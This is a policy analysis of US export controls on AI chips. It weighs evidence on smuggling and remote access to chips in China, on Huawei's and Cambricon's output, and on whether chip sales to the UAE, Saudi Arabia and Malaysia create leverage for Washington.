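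Until November 2026 Washington mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they were forbidden to buy, such as Blackwell chips, because its controls applied to where a chip went. A new rule took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. About 760 H200s or 214 B300s would reach the limit, a little over a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.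 The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

Rhodium Group estimated in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) that the United States would have six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese companies could use. The ratio would rise to twelve if Washington enforced its controls on rental and smuggling and also stopped licensing the H200. If the American total stayed the same, that would halve the compute available to Chinese companies.

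Over a longer period, the effect depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows. In the same scenario, Rhodium expects the American lead to reach seventeen to one by 2030 if production grows slowly, but to fall to five to one if it grows quickly. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Chinese AI is clearly sensitive to a cutoff, and its vulnerability depends on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

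### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought American chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods used indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips had left legal supply chains, and gave about 530,000. The other estimated how many chips traders had sold inside China, and gave about 700,000. Public allegations alone account for nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because investigators may have detected anything from a tenth to four fifths of the trade.

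Trade statistics also point to a large flow. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. For 2026, the SemiAnalysis report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated the value visible in public trade data to be at least about $11 billion, more than three times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in China. But these customs records include ordinary servers, and two countries' figures rarely match even for honest trade. SemiAnalysis is confident that many of the servers contained AI chips because their average price was high, but the price doesn't prove how many.

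Nvidia's position on chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026, after the board had reinstated him as chief executive, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is still investigating.

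### Reliance without leverage

The smuggled and rented chips are strong evidence that Chinese developers rely on American technology. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, and buyers can't count on Nvidia to repair them. Companies would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks if Chinese chips could do the same work.

They are also evidence against part of the case for licensed sales. Lutnick hoped that sales would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, but many kept using it when Washington blocked sales of the best chips, much as the Soviet bloc had kept copying IBM. Defenders of the sales can answer that Chinese engineers learned CUDA on chips they bought legally, including the A100, H800 and H20, and that the habit may fade if no more arrive. The evidence so far doesn't rule this out, because Chinese companies have never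 gone long without American chips from some source.

Smuggled chips give Washington almost no leverage because it has already banned the trade and can only threaten to enforce the ban better. Rented chips offer more leverage, as Brandt argued, but Washington needed to know who was renting what before it could make a precise threat, and it had no general system for finding out.

The last measure of dependence is how the buyer responds to a threat. After halting H20 sales in 2025, Washington lifted some of its own controls to get magnets, and by early December 2026 Beijing had made no known concession to keep American chips coming. The remote-access rule threatens far more compute than the H20 ban did, but it doesn't test Beijing's response either, because BIS presented it as a way to close a gap in the controls and demanded nothing from Beijing in return for restoring access.

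## Did controls or sales do more to speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Chinese chipmakers probably won customers sooner because of American controls. But there is little sign that selling American chips to China has slowed those companies down. In 2025 and 2026 they seem to have sold nearly every AI chip they could make, and they needed memory and better factories more than orders. China had also been funding its own chip industry for years before October 2022.

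### The missing comparison

Defenders of the sales say that Washington created Huawei's market by keeping Nvidia out of it. Critics say that Beijing had settled on self-reliance anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened if the Chinese government had spent the same money on chips but Nvidia had been free to sell any chip in China. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many AI chips China would have made then, how good they would have been and who would have bought them.

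A fair comparison would also hold the other American controls constant. Restricting Nvidia's chips makes Chinese companies buy more from Huawei, but restricting foreign chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaves Huawei with fewer chips to sell. Defenders of the sales object mainly to the ban on chips, but Washington restricted chips and machines on the same day, so Huawei's record since then reflects both.

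Researchers can partly answer this question by comparing companies that the controls hit with similar ones that they spared. They can also track Chinese chip sales when Washington changes the rules. If the defenders are right, those sales should speed up after each ban and slow down when American chips return, whereas the critics would expect sales to mostly follow the opening of new factories.

### Plans from before October 2022

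Beijing set up a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, puts its first phase at about $20 billion and its second, begun in 2019, at $28 billion. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for Chinese-made chips to take 70 percent of the domestic market within ten years. The five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 both made technological self-reliance a national priority (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before Washington restricted AI chips.

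The critics are right about Beijing's intentions. But some of this policy followed earlier American pressure. Washington cut off ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in May 2019, and the Big Fund's second phase came after the ZTE ban. The plans had also done little to move AI chip buyers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia claimed 95 percent of the Chinese market in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*.

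Beijing started a third phase of the fund in May 2024 with about $47 billion, nearly as much as the first two phases combined. The second phase was 40 percent larger than the first, and another 40 percent increase would have brought the third to about $39 billion. By this rough estimate, the controls of 2022 and 2023 account for perhaps $8 billion of the third phase. Three figures are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with a government that was already spending heavily and then spent somewhat more.

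The controls may have changed the thinking of Chinese companies more than that of their government. Private buyers who had ignored Beijing's self-sufficiency targets now had their own reason to meet them. In October 2022, experts quoted by BusinessLIVE (2022) expected a "Sputnik" moment that would push Chinese chipmakers to develop their own engineering solutions, even if these failed commercially. Sixth Tone reported that an investor at a state-owned fund said even companies outside the controls should consider buying Chinese or other non-American equipment, in case Washington targeted them later. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the outcome as a "more unified, urgent" push for self-sufficiency.

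### Chinese sales when the rules changed

Huawei doesn't publish its revenue from Ascend chips. Its smaller rival Cambricon sells little besides AI chips and publishes accounts every quarter, so its sales are easier to follow.

After the first controls, Cambricon's revenue fell slightly, from 729 million yuan in 2022 to 709 million in 2023. The controls restricted Nvidia, its main competitor, but Nvidia was still selling China the A800 and H800 for most of 2023. In December 2022, BIS also put Cambricon on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, which stopped TSMC from making Cambricon's chips.

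Growth came later, while the H20 was on sale.

| Quarter | Could Nvidia sell the H20 in China? | Cambricon's revenue (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | Yes | 0.12 billion |
| October–December 2024 | Yes | 0.99 billion |
| January–March 2025 | Yes | 1.11 billion |
| April–June 2025 | No, from 9 April | 1.77 billion |
| July–September 2025 | Licensed in August, but Beijing discouraged orders | 1.73 billion |

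Cambricon's revenue grew about ninefold in two quarters when any Chinese company could legally buy H20s. It then rose by almost 60 percent in the quarter after Washington stopped the sales, as the defenders would predict. But advanced chips take months to make, so work on many of the chips delivered that spring must have begun before the ban. Customers may also have ordered early because they expected a ban, in which case the threat of controls caused some of the growth.

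The later relaxations of US controls are of little use for testing how sales affect Chinese chipmaking. Washington licensed the H20 again in August 2025 and made H200 sales possible in January 2026, but Beijing kept nearly all of these chips out for months. Huawei shipped 572,000 cards in the first half of 2026, about 40 percent more than in an average half of 2025. Because Nvidia was delivering almost no H200s, that growth is weak evidence of how Huawei would do if they were openly on sale.

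### What economists have measured

No study isolates the effect of the ban on AI chips, but several measure the effects of related controls. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar unaffected group.

The newest study, by Jin and colleagues, concerns software. It counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied the code of projects related to language models around four American policy events. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States. This is consistent with a move towards technology that Washington can't withdraw, though Chinese open models were also spreading quickly in these years for other reasons.

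Bonnet and colleagues studied monthly exports of 32 kinds of chip-related products from the United States and six other economies between January 2017 and August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent after the controls, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. Other economies' exports of chipmaking machines to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year, partly because Chinese companies were stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan imposed their own limits. China's share of the world's chip output also grew sharply during 2023, which the economists attribute to factories that Beijing had supported for years. But their production data cover all kinds of chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

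The Entity List hurts the companies on it. Economists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared 149 listed Chinese firms with about 2,100 similar ones in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). Over the five years after listing, the listed firms' revenue was on average 58 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and their employment 33 percent lower. Revenue fell soonest among makers of electronics and computers. The damage may be greater, because the sample left out firms that closed or stopped reporting within three years.

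Research tends to find that export controls increase innovation in the country they target. In 2007 Washington restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials had listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported products in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by about 90 percent. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent.

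Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent, while their other patents did not increase significantly. Huawei is in a similar position today, since it makes a substitute for chips that American companies may no longer sell freely. This is the best econometric evidence for the defenders, but it has two weaknesses. First, officials kept the products with the most military value on the list, and Beijing may have subsidised those more heavily after 2007 even without the controls. Second, a company that patents a product may still be far from making it in volume.

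Results for the Entity List are less consistent. Using data from 2017 to 2022, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) found in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* that companies traded on China's stock exchanges filed more patents and spent more on research after Washington added them to the list. Other economists have found that firms on the list file fewer and weaker patents, largely because they lose their American research partners.

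These findings are compatible, because a company can do more research and still sell less. Together they suggest that controls make Chinese firms try harder, and that controls on what a firm needs for production also shrink the firm. A ban on Nvidia's chips makes Huawei, at least, try harder without shrinking it, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have both effects.

### Short of orders or short of chips?

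How many sales imports take from Chinese chipmakers depends on the size of the shortage. If buyers want *D* chips, Chinese makers can produce *S* and imports come to *M*, then

sales lost to imports = M − (D − S), or zero if this is negative

Suppose Chinese buyers want 4 million chips and import 1 million.

| Chinese makers can produce | Shortage without imports | Sales lost to imports |
|---|---|---|
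| 2 million | 2 million | 0 |
| 3.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 4 million | 0 | 1 million |

China's situation in 2025 clearly fit the first row of the table. IDC counted about 4 million cards bought in China, of which Chinese makers supplied 1.65 million. They would have had to produce about 2.4 times as many to replace imports. Heim's much lower estimate of Huawei's output implies an even larger shortage.

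The shortage continued in 2026, even though DIGITIMES expected Chinese output of high-end chips to more than double to 2.12 million. American exporters applied to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved about 879,000. Even if only half of the requested chips reflected demand that Chinese makers couldn't meet, the approved chips would have met only about half of it. Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August.

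Prices also rose. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its coming Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* adds that the price of the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. It also reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese maker, doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up GPUs it had meant to use itself.

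Higher memory prices explain part of these increases. But a company that was short of orders would struggle to pass so much of its costs on to customers, and it wouldn't have to hand over its own chips.

Huawei raised its prices in the same quarter that Nvidia finally delivered H200s in quantity. If Nvidia sold about 69,000 to 96,000, their combined processing performance equaled that of 90,000 to 126,000 Huawei 910Cs, or about 31 to 44 percent of the roughly 286,000 cards Huawei had been shipping per quarter. If imports on that scale were taking business from Huawei, it should have had unsold chips or cut its prices.

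Imports can reduce Huawei's revenue even when they don't reduce the number of chips it sells. Without any H200 imports, Huawei could presumably have charged even more. An extra 20,000 yuan on each of 100,000 cards would bring in 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million, which Huawei could spend on research. Imports may also deprive Huawei of the leading laboratories' help in improving its training software. In 2025 and 2026, the case for taking business from Huawei depended on these smaller losses.

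### What limits Chinese production

Many of the chips that Chinese factories make don't work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield, the share of its AI chips that work, had risen to nearly 40 percent from about 20 percent a year before. That alone would roughly double the number of working chips from the same machines. In December 2025, Bloomberg put Cambricon's yield on its best chips at only about 20 percent. Cambricon shipped about 116,000 AI chips in 2025 and hoped to sell more than 500,000 in 2026, but Tom's Hardware doubted it could get the materials for its newest model.

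The machines that Chinese companies bought in 2022 and 2023 give them room to expand, and better yields would help further, but memory is the harder limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that China's memory makers had a record year in 2026, but that none of them was yet producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei designed its own HBM for the 950DT chip and was already shipping some, but did not name the manufacturer. Huawei's output could grow much faster than American estimates assume if it has found a domestic manufacturer, or fall if it is using up a stockpile.

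US controls on chipmaking machines and memory weaken the case for selling AI chips, because they keep Chinese output low and so leave Huawei with few sales to lose. If those controls fail, Chinese makers will eventually have a surplus of chips.

### When capacity catches up

Some forecasters expect that to happen. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales of AI servers in China, helped by geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* forecast a 90 percent share for Chinese chips. That share would not show that China had enough chips, because Beijing could reach it by keeping imports out during a shortage. Falling prices and shorter waits for Huawei's chips would be better signs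 of sufficient supply.

Demand is also growing, so the shortage could last even if output doubles every year. It may end sooner for inference than for training, since Chinese chips already run trained models well. Cheap American inference chips would then be the imports most likely to hurt Huawei. H200s sold for training would take fewer of Huawei's sales because its chips are less competitive for training.

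Defenders of chip sales can reply that companies plan factories years ahead. A firm deciding in 2026 whether to build one for 2029 might not build it if it expected to lose orders to Nvidia by then. This argument is sound for private investors who believe Nvidia will return. But the state pays for much of China's chip industry, and Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 gave investors good reason to expect continued protection.

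ITIF draws a different lesson from that protection, arguing that China "could not have designed a better policy" than the American ban. As evidence, it cites Beijing's decision to bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025. That decision does suggest that Beijing valued a protected market, but it also means that Beijing could protect the market without American help, so lifting the ban gave Nvidia very little of it. The ban may have mattered more earlier, when Beijing was less willing to make its own companies go without good chips.

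ITIF's economic model also predicts a smaller gain for Chinese companies than its argument implies. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if the United States stopped all chip sales to China. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. Firms in mainland China would gain only $9 billion, about 12 percent of the American loss. But the model covers every kind of chip. Buyers of AI chips can't turn to South Korea or Europe in the same way, so Huawei and its Chinese rivals would probably gain a larger share of Nvidia's lost sales.

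### Did American companies cut their research?

Long worries mainly that American chipmakers with less revenue will spend less on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and finds no substantial evidence that the controls harmed innovation. But the AI boom was raising many of these companies' revenues at the time, so they might have spent more on research without the controls.

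*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compares American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese companies with other American firms of similar size in the same industry. It finds that the affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also declined, and they did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries over the next three years. Their Chinese customers formed new ties with Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* relies on these results to argue that the controls hurt American firms.

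But the suppliers did not significantly reduce their capital spending, which suggests they still expected to grow. Capital spending doesn't measure research, though, and Bonnet and colleagues cite another study in which American suppliers of restricted products became less innovative.

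## Does selling build dependence in countries other than China?

Selling American chips to countries that can't make their own probably makes them dependent. But the clearest cases of a buyer changing its conduct came when the US government was withholding chips or threatening to. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have no company like Huawei and little prospect of one, so if the dependence argument fails there, it is unlikely to hold anywhere.

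### What the Gulf states were promised

Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025 and announced AI deals in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, was to build it with American partners. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

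| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips discussed in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year | Several hundred thousand over five years, starting with 18,000 |
| Investment promised in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion, later raised to nearly $1 trillion |
| Licence rules in late 2026 | No licence for the government and ten named companies | Licence required |
| Reported progress | Two buildings finished, for 200 megawatts | An expansion of 84 megawatts planned |

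The first approvals were much smaller than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements.

By December 2026 builders had finished two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus, and engineers were preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. That is a tenth of what the UAE could have imported in two years under the reported terms. Some chips went elsewhere. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes another Emirati company's purchase, and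 G42's data-centre subsidiary will soon deliver a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

Humain's 84 megawatts of AI computing capacity were still a plan in October. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

### Access that expires

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries, mostly NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, and neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia belongs to the group, as Freifeld notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

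The change, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for AI chips but exempts Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. State-owned corporations get no automatic exemption. Others can apply to be added, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The usual restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply. In *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs stresses that BIS must approve each recipient by name.

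G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To stay on the list, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The deadline lets Washington threaten to end the exemption without writing a new rule. But the exemption also replaces the scrutiny of individual licences, which officials used to argue over. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for such debate.

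If G42 becomes an American company, Washington will have legal authority over it as well as leverage from its need for chips. That is firmer control than the addiction Lutnick described, but few foreign companies would accept it.

### When G42 gave up Huawei

G42 is also the best example of a buyer changing its conduct for access to chips. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. In October 2023 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for AI chips to the UAE and many other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Two months later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the deal included security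 assurances to the US and UAE governments.

G42 made a real concession on something Washington cared about, and Washington has never obtained a concession of that kind from Beijing by offering or withholding chips. But G42 gave way because it wanted future chips that Washington was holding back, as well as Microsoft's money, not because years of purchases had locked it in. The case is therefore stronger evidence for restricting chips and then offering them on conditions than for selling first and expecting influence later.

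The concession was also narrow, because it only involved replacing equipment in one company's data centres. Huawei still supplied Emirati phone networks. Washington had made a much larger demand when it wanted Huawei removed from those networks, and in 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters partly for that reason.

A strict rule against bargaining might have prevented this deal, which seems to have served American security. Washington asked the company to cut its Chinese ties. Unlike an investment pledge, that condition reduced the danger of the sale itself, because a company without those ties is less likely to let chips leak to China.

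### What Washington received

The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge amounts to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual economic output. Its sovereign wealth funds can pay for part of that, but some of the investments would probably have happened anyway, and nobody can easily tell which.

One part of the pledge does have a strategic purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. If the UAE keeps that promise, the sales will add to compute in the United States as well as in Abu Dhabi, which Saudi and Emirati spending on American property or factories would not do.

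BIS also justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's support in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Chips are unlikely to have been the reason for this support. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by 观察者网, the UAE first advised Washington against the war and hardened its position after Iranian drones struck the country. The UAE then carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran. Emirati officials later used the alliance to argue for better access to technology.

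Fighting beside the United States makes the UAE a more valuable partner, but doesn't show that the UAE can keep chips away from Chinese users. BIS also had the more relevant reason that the UAE had built up its own export controls and worked with an American control officer stationed there. Critics in Washington had worried for years that G42 might serve Chinese customers. A Hudson Institute fellow also told the Journal that the UAE had not proved it could protect the data centres.

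The Trump family's business with the UAE has made the decision harder to defend. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, a fund under Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Trump's June 2026 financial disclosure showed that he made $263 million from the deal.

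The White House denies any conflict of interest. Kessler, the head of BIS, said the talks on export controls had not involved the Trump family or the company's executives. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, cited the investment when she objected to the rule. The investment does not prove that anyone influenced the decision, and the war could also explain its timing. But when officials approve buyers by name and cite money and loyalty among their reasons, outsiders can do little to check whether a private interest played a part. The tie would have mattered less if officials had used a published technical standard.

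### Selling the whole stack

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under it, groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can support the ones it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A country that buys every layer from American companies would have more to replace if it switched to other suppliers.

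Rhodium Group saw such efforts as part of a wider policy to lock in dependence on American AI infrastructure abroad and confine Huawei to China. The Gulf deals did not result from the programme, because Trump announced them two months before he signed the order. Countries where Huawei was already competing are a better test of what American diplomacy and money can achieve.

In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $480 million), which the state-linked Telekom Malaysia would manage. Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Сизов's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (2026) reports that Huawei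 was also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government and that Trump's officials were preparing a rival bid.

In late October Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and asked for American companies to have a part in the project. Rubio argued that Malaysia had made room for Huawei alongside Sweden's Ericsson in its 5G network and should do the same for American companies in AI. By December Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one American and one Chinese, according to unnamed sources in *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. 凤凰网's summary of the same report adds that IBM would lead the American group, which includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

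The United States also offered $50 million, about a tenth of the project's original cost. US chip restrictions would not affect the American system. Malaysian officials disliked the request but planned to agree. They had wanted a single platform for government data, and now have to decide which system will hold the classified data.

American pressure had some effect, since Malaysia had been leaning towards Huawei alone. But Washington had to subsidise its own companies' entry and still did not displace Huawei. Malaysia ended up with two suppliers and a contribution from one of them. If this is what the export programme can achieve where Huawei competes, its customers will be able to compare offers.

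### Malaysia's larger dependence

The national project is tiny compared with Malaysia's commercial data centres, which have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021. Many need American chips, and some serve Chinese tenants. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

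The threat of restrictions worked quickly in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, while American investigators were looking into smuggling, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A day later, bankers were saying that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

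On 16 November, Washington announced its remote-access rule along with the new licence requirement for Malaysia. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia then urged data centres to cut ties with seven companies that Washington had blacklisted (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026).

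These are better signs of leverage than anything Washington has got from China with chips. Malaysia's government changed its plans within weeks because an industry it valued could not easily replace its American supply. But its concessions were limited. Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of chips being re-exported and would not simply accuse companies. On 1 December Anwar accepted the new rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

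The episode also gave Malaysian banks and officials a reason to want a second supplier. Malaysia was already considering Huawei before November, so the new rule didn't cause that interest, but it makes the Chinese half of the national project look more prudent.

### Sovereign AI on Nvidia chips

Many governments now fund "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems they control. The cutoff of Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened the case for it. But Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could train leading models, because two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for such work. Other states can run models on their own computers, hold open models in reserve, share capacity with neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access.

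Sovereign AI programmes can make buyers less dependent on American cloud and model companies but more dependent on Nvidia. Aleria presents its 16,000 Nvidia chips as sovereign AI for Abu Dhabi. If it runs open models on them, no American order can switch those models off overnight. But Aleria will need Nvidia again when it expands or replaces its chips. Nvidia can therefore gain from fears about relying on American cloud and model companies, at least until buyers have another source of good chips.

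American officials have tried to calm these fears. In July 2026 Rubio told diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to a cable described in The Star's *Exclusive-Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026). Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* reported in September that Lutnick had called the June controls a one-off. Two months later the Commerce Department put Malaysia and its neighbours under the new licensing rule.

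### What the Gulf can withhold

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can also supply the money, land and large amounts of electricity that American companies want for data centres. Under the terms reported in May 2025, four fifths of the UAE's chips would go to American companies. Nearly 60 percent of the expansion planned by the Saudi company Humain is for an American customer.

A cutoff would therefore hurt Americans too. Hirschman expected lobbying in the dependent country, but it would also happen in Washington, where Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI could urge officials not to cut off data centres they were already using. Each new American tenant makes the UAE's chip supply more secure and a US threat to stop it less believable.

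The host government could also threaten the tenants, for example by raising the price of power or restricting access to a site. It would lose a lot by doing so, since the data centres would be worth little without new chips. The dependence is mutual, but the UAE would have more trouble replacing Nvidia than an American cloud company would have finding another place to build.

### Could Huawei have supplied these countries?

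Defenders of the Gulf deals answer most objections by saying that Huawei would take these markets if Washington refused to sell. Huawei wants them, but the quantities reported so far are very small, and there is no reliable public total of its AI chip exports. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the statement a day later. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older chips.

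Even the Malaysian project would not change this much. At the 2025 price of Huawei's systems, about $21,000 per chip, Malaysia's whole budget would have bought

$480 million ÷ $21,000 ≈ 23,000 chips

That is about 4 percent of the cards Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026. The true number would be lower, because the budget also has to pay for buildings and software.

The Gulf would need far more. The 100,000 Blackwells that could fit in the first Abu Dhabi buildings would have about as much processing performance, if they were B300s, as

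100,000 × 56,000 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 467,000 Huawei 910Cs

Huawei would have had to send Abu Dhabi more than four fifths of the chips it shipped within China during those six months, when it was running out of chips for its Chinese customers. If the United States had refused to sell chips to the Gulf in 2025 and 2026, the main effect would have been less compute there.

American sales are only part of the reason Huawei exports few chips. Rhodium notes that in 2025 BIS issued guidance treating the use of Ascend chips as a violation of US export controls, which gave foreign buyers a legal reason to avoid them. The defenders' case will grow stronger if Huawei's output rises. Beijing might also export some chips even during a shortage at home, because a few thousand in a foreign government's data centre could win Huawei years of further work.

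### Why these buyers differ from China

The UAE, like China, can pay for a substitute for Nvidia's chips, but it has no chip industry to build one. Malaysia assembles and tests many chips but can't make advanced AI processors. Spending more on domestic development would not give either country a replacement for Nvidia within several years, so they are less likely than China to respond to the threat of a cutoff by investing in their own chips.

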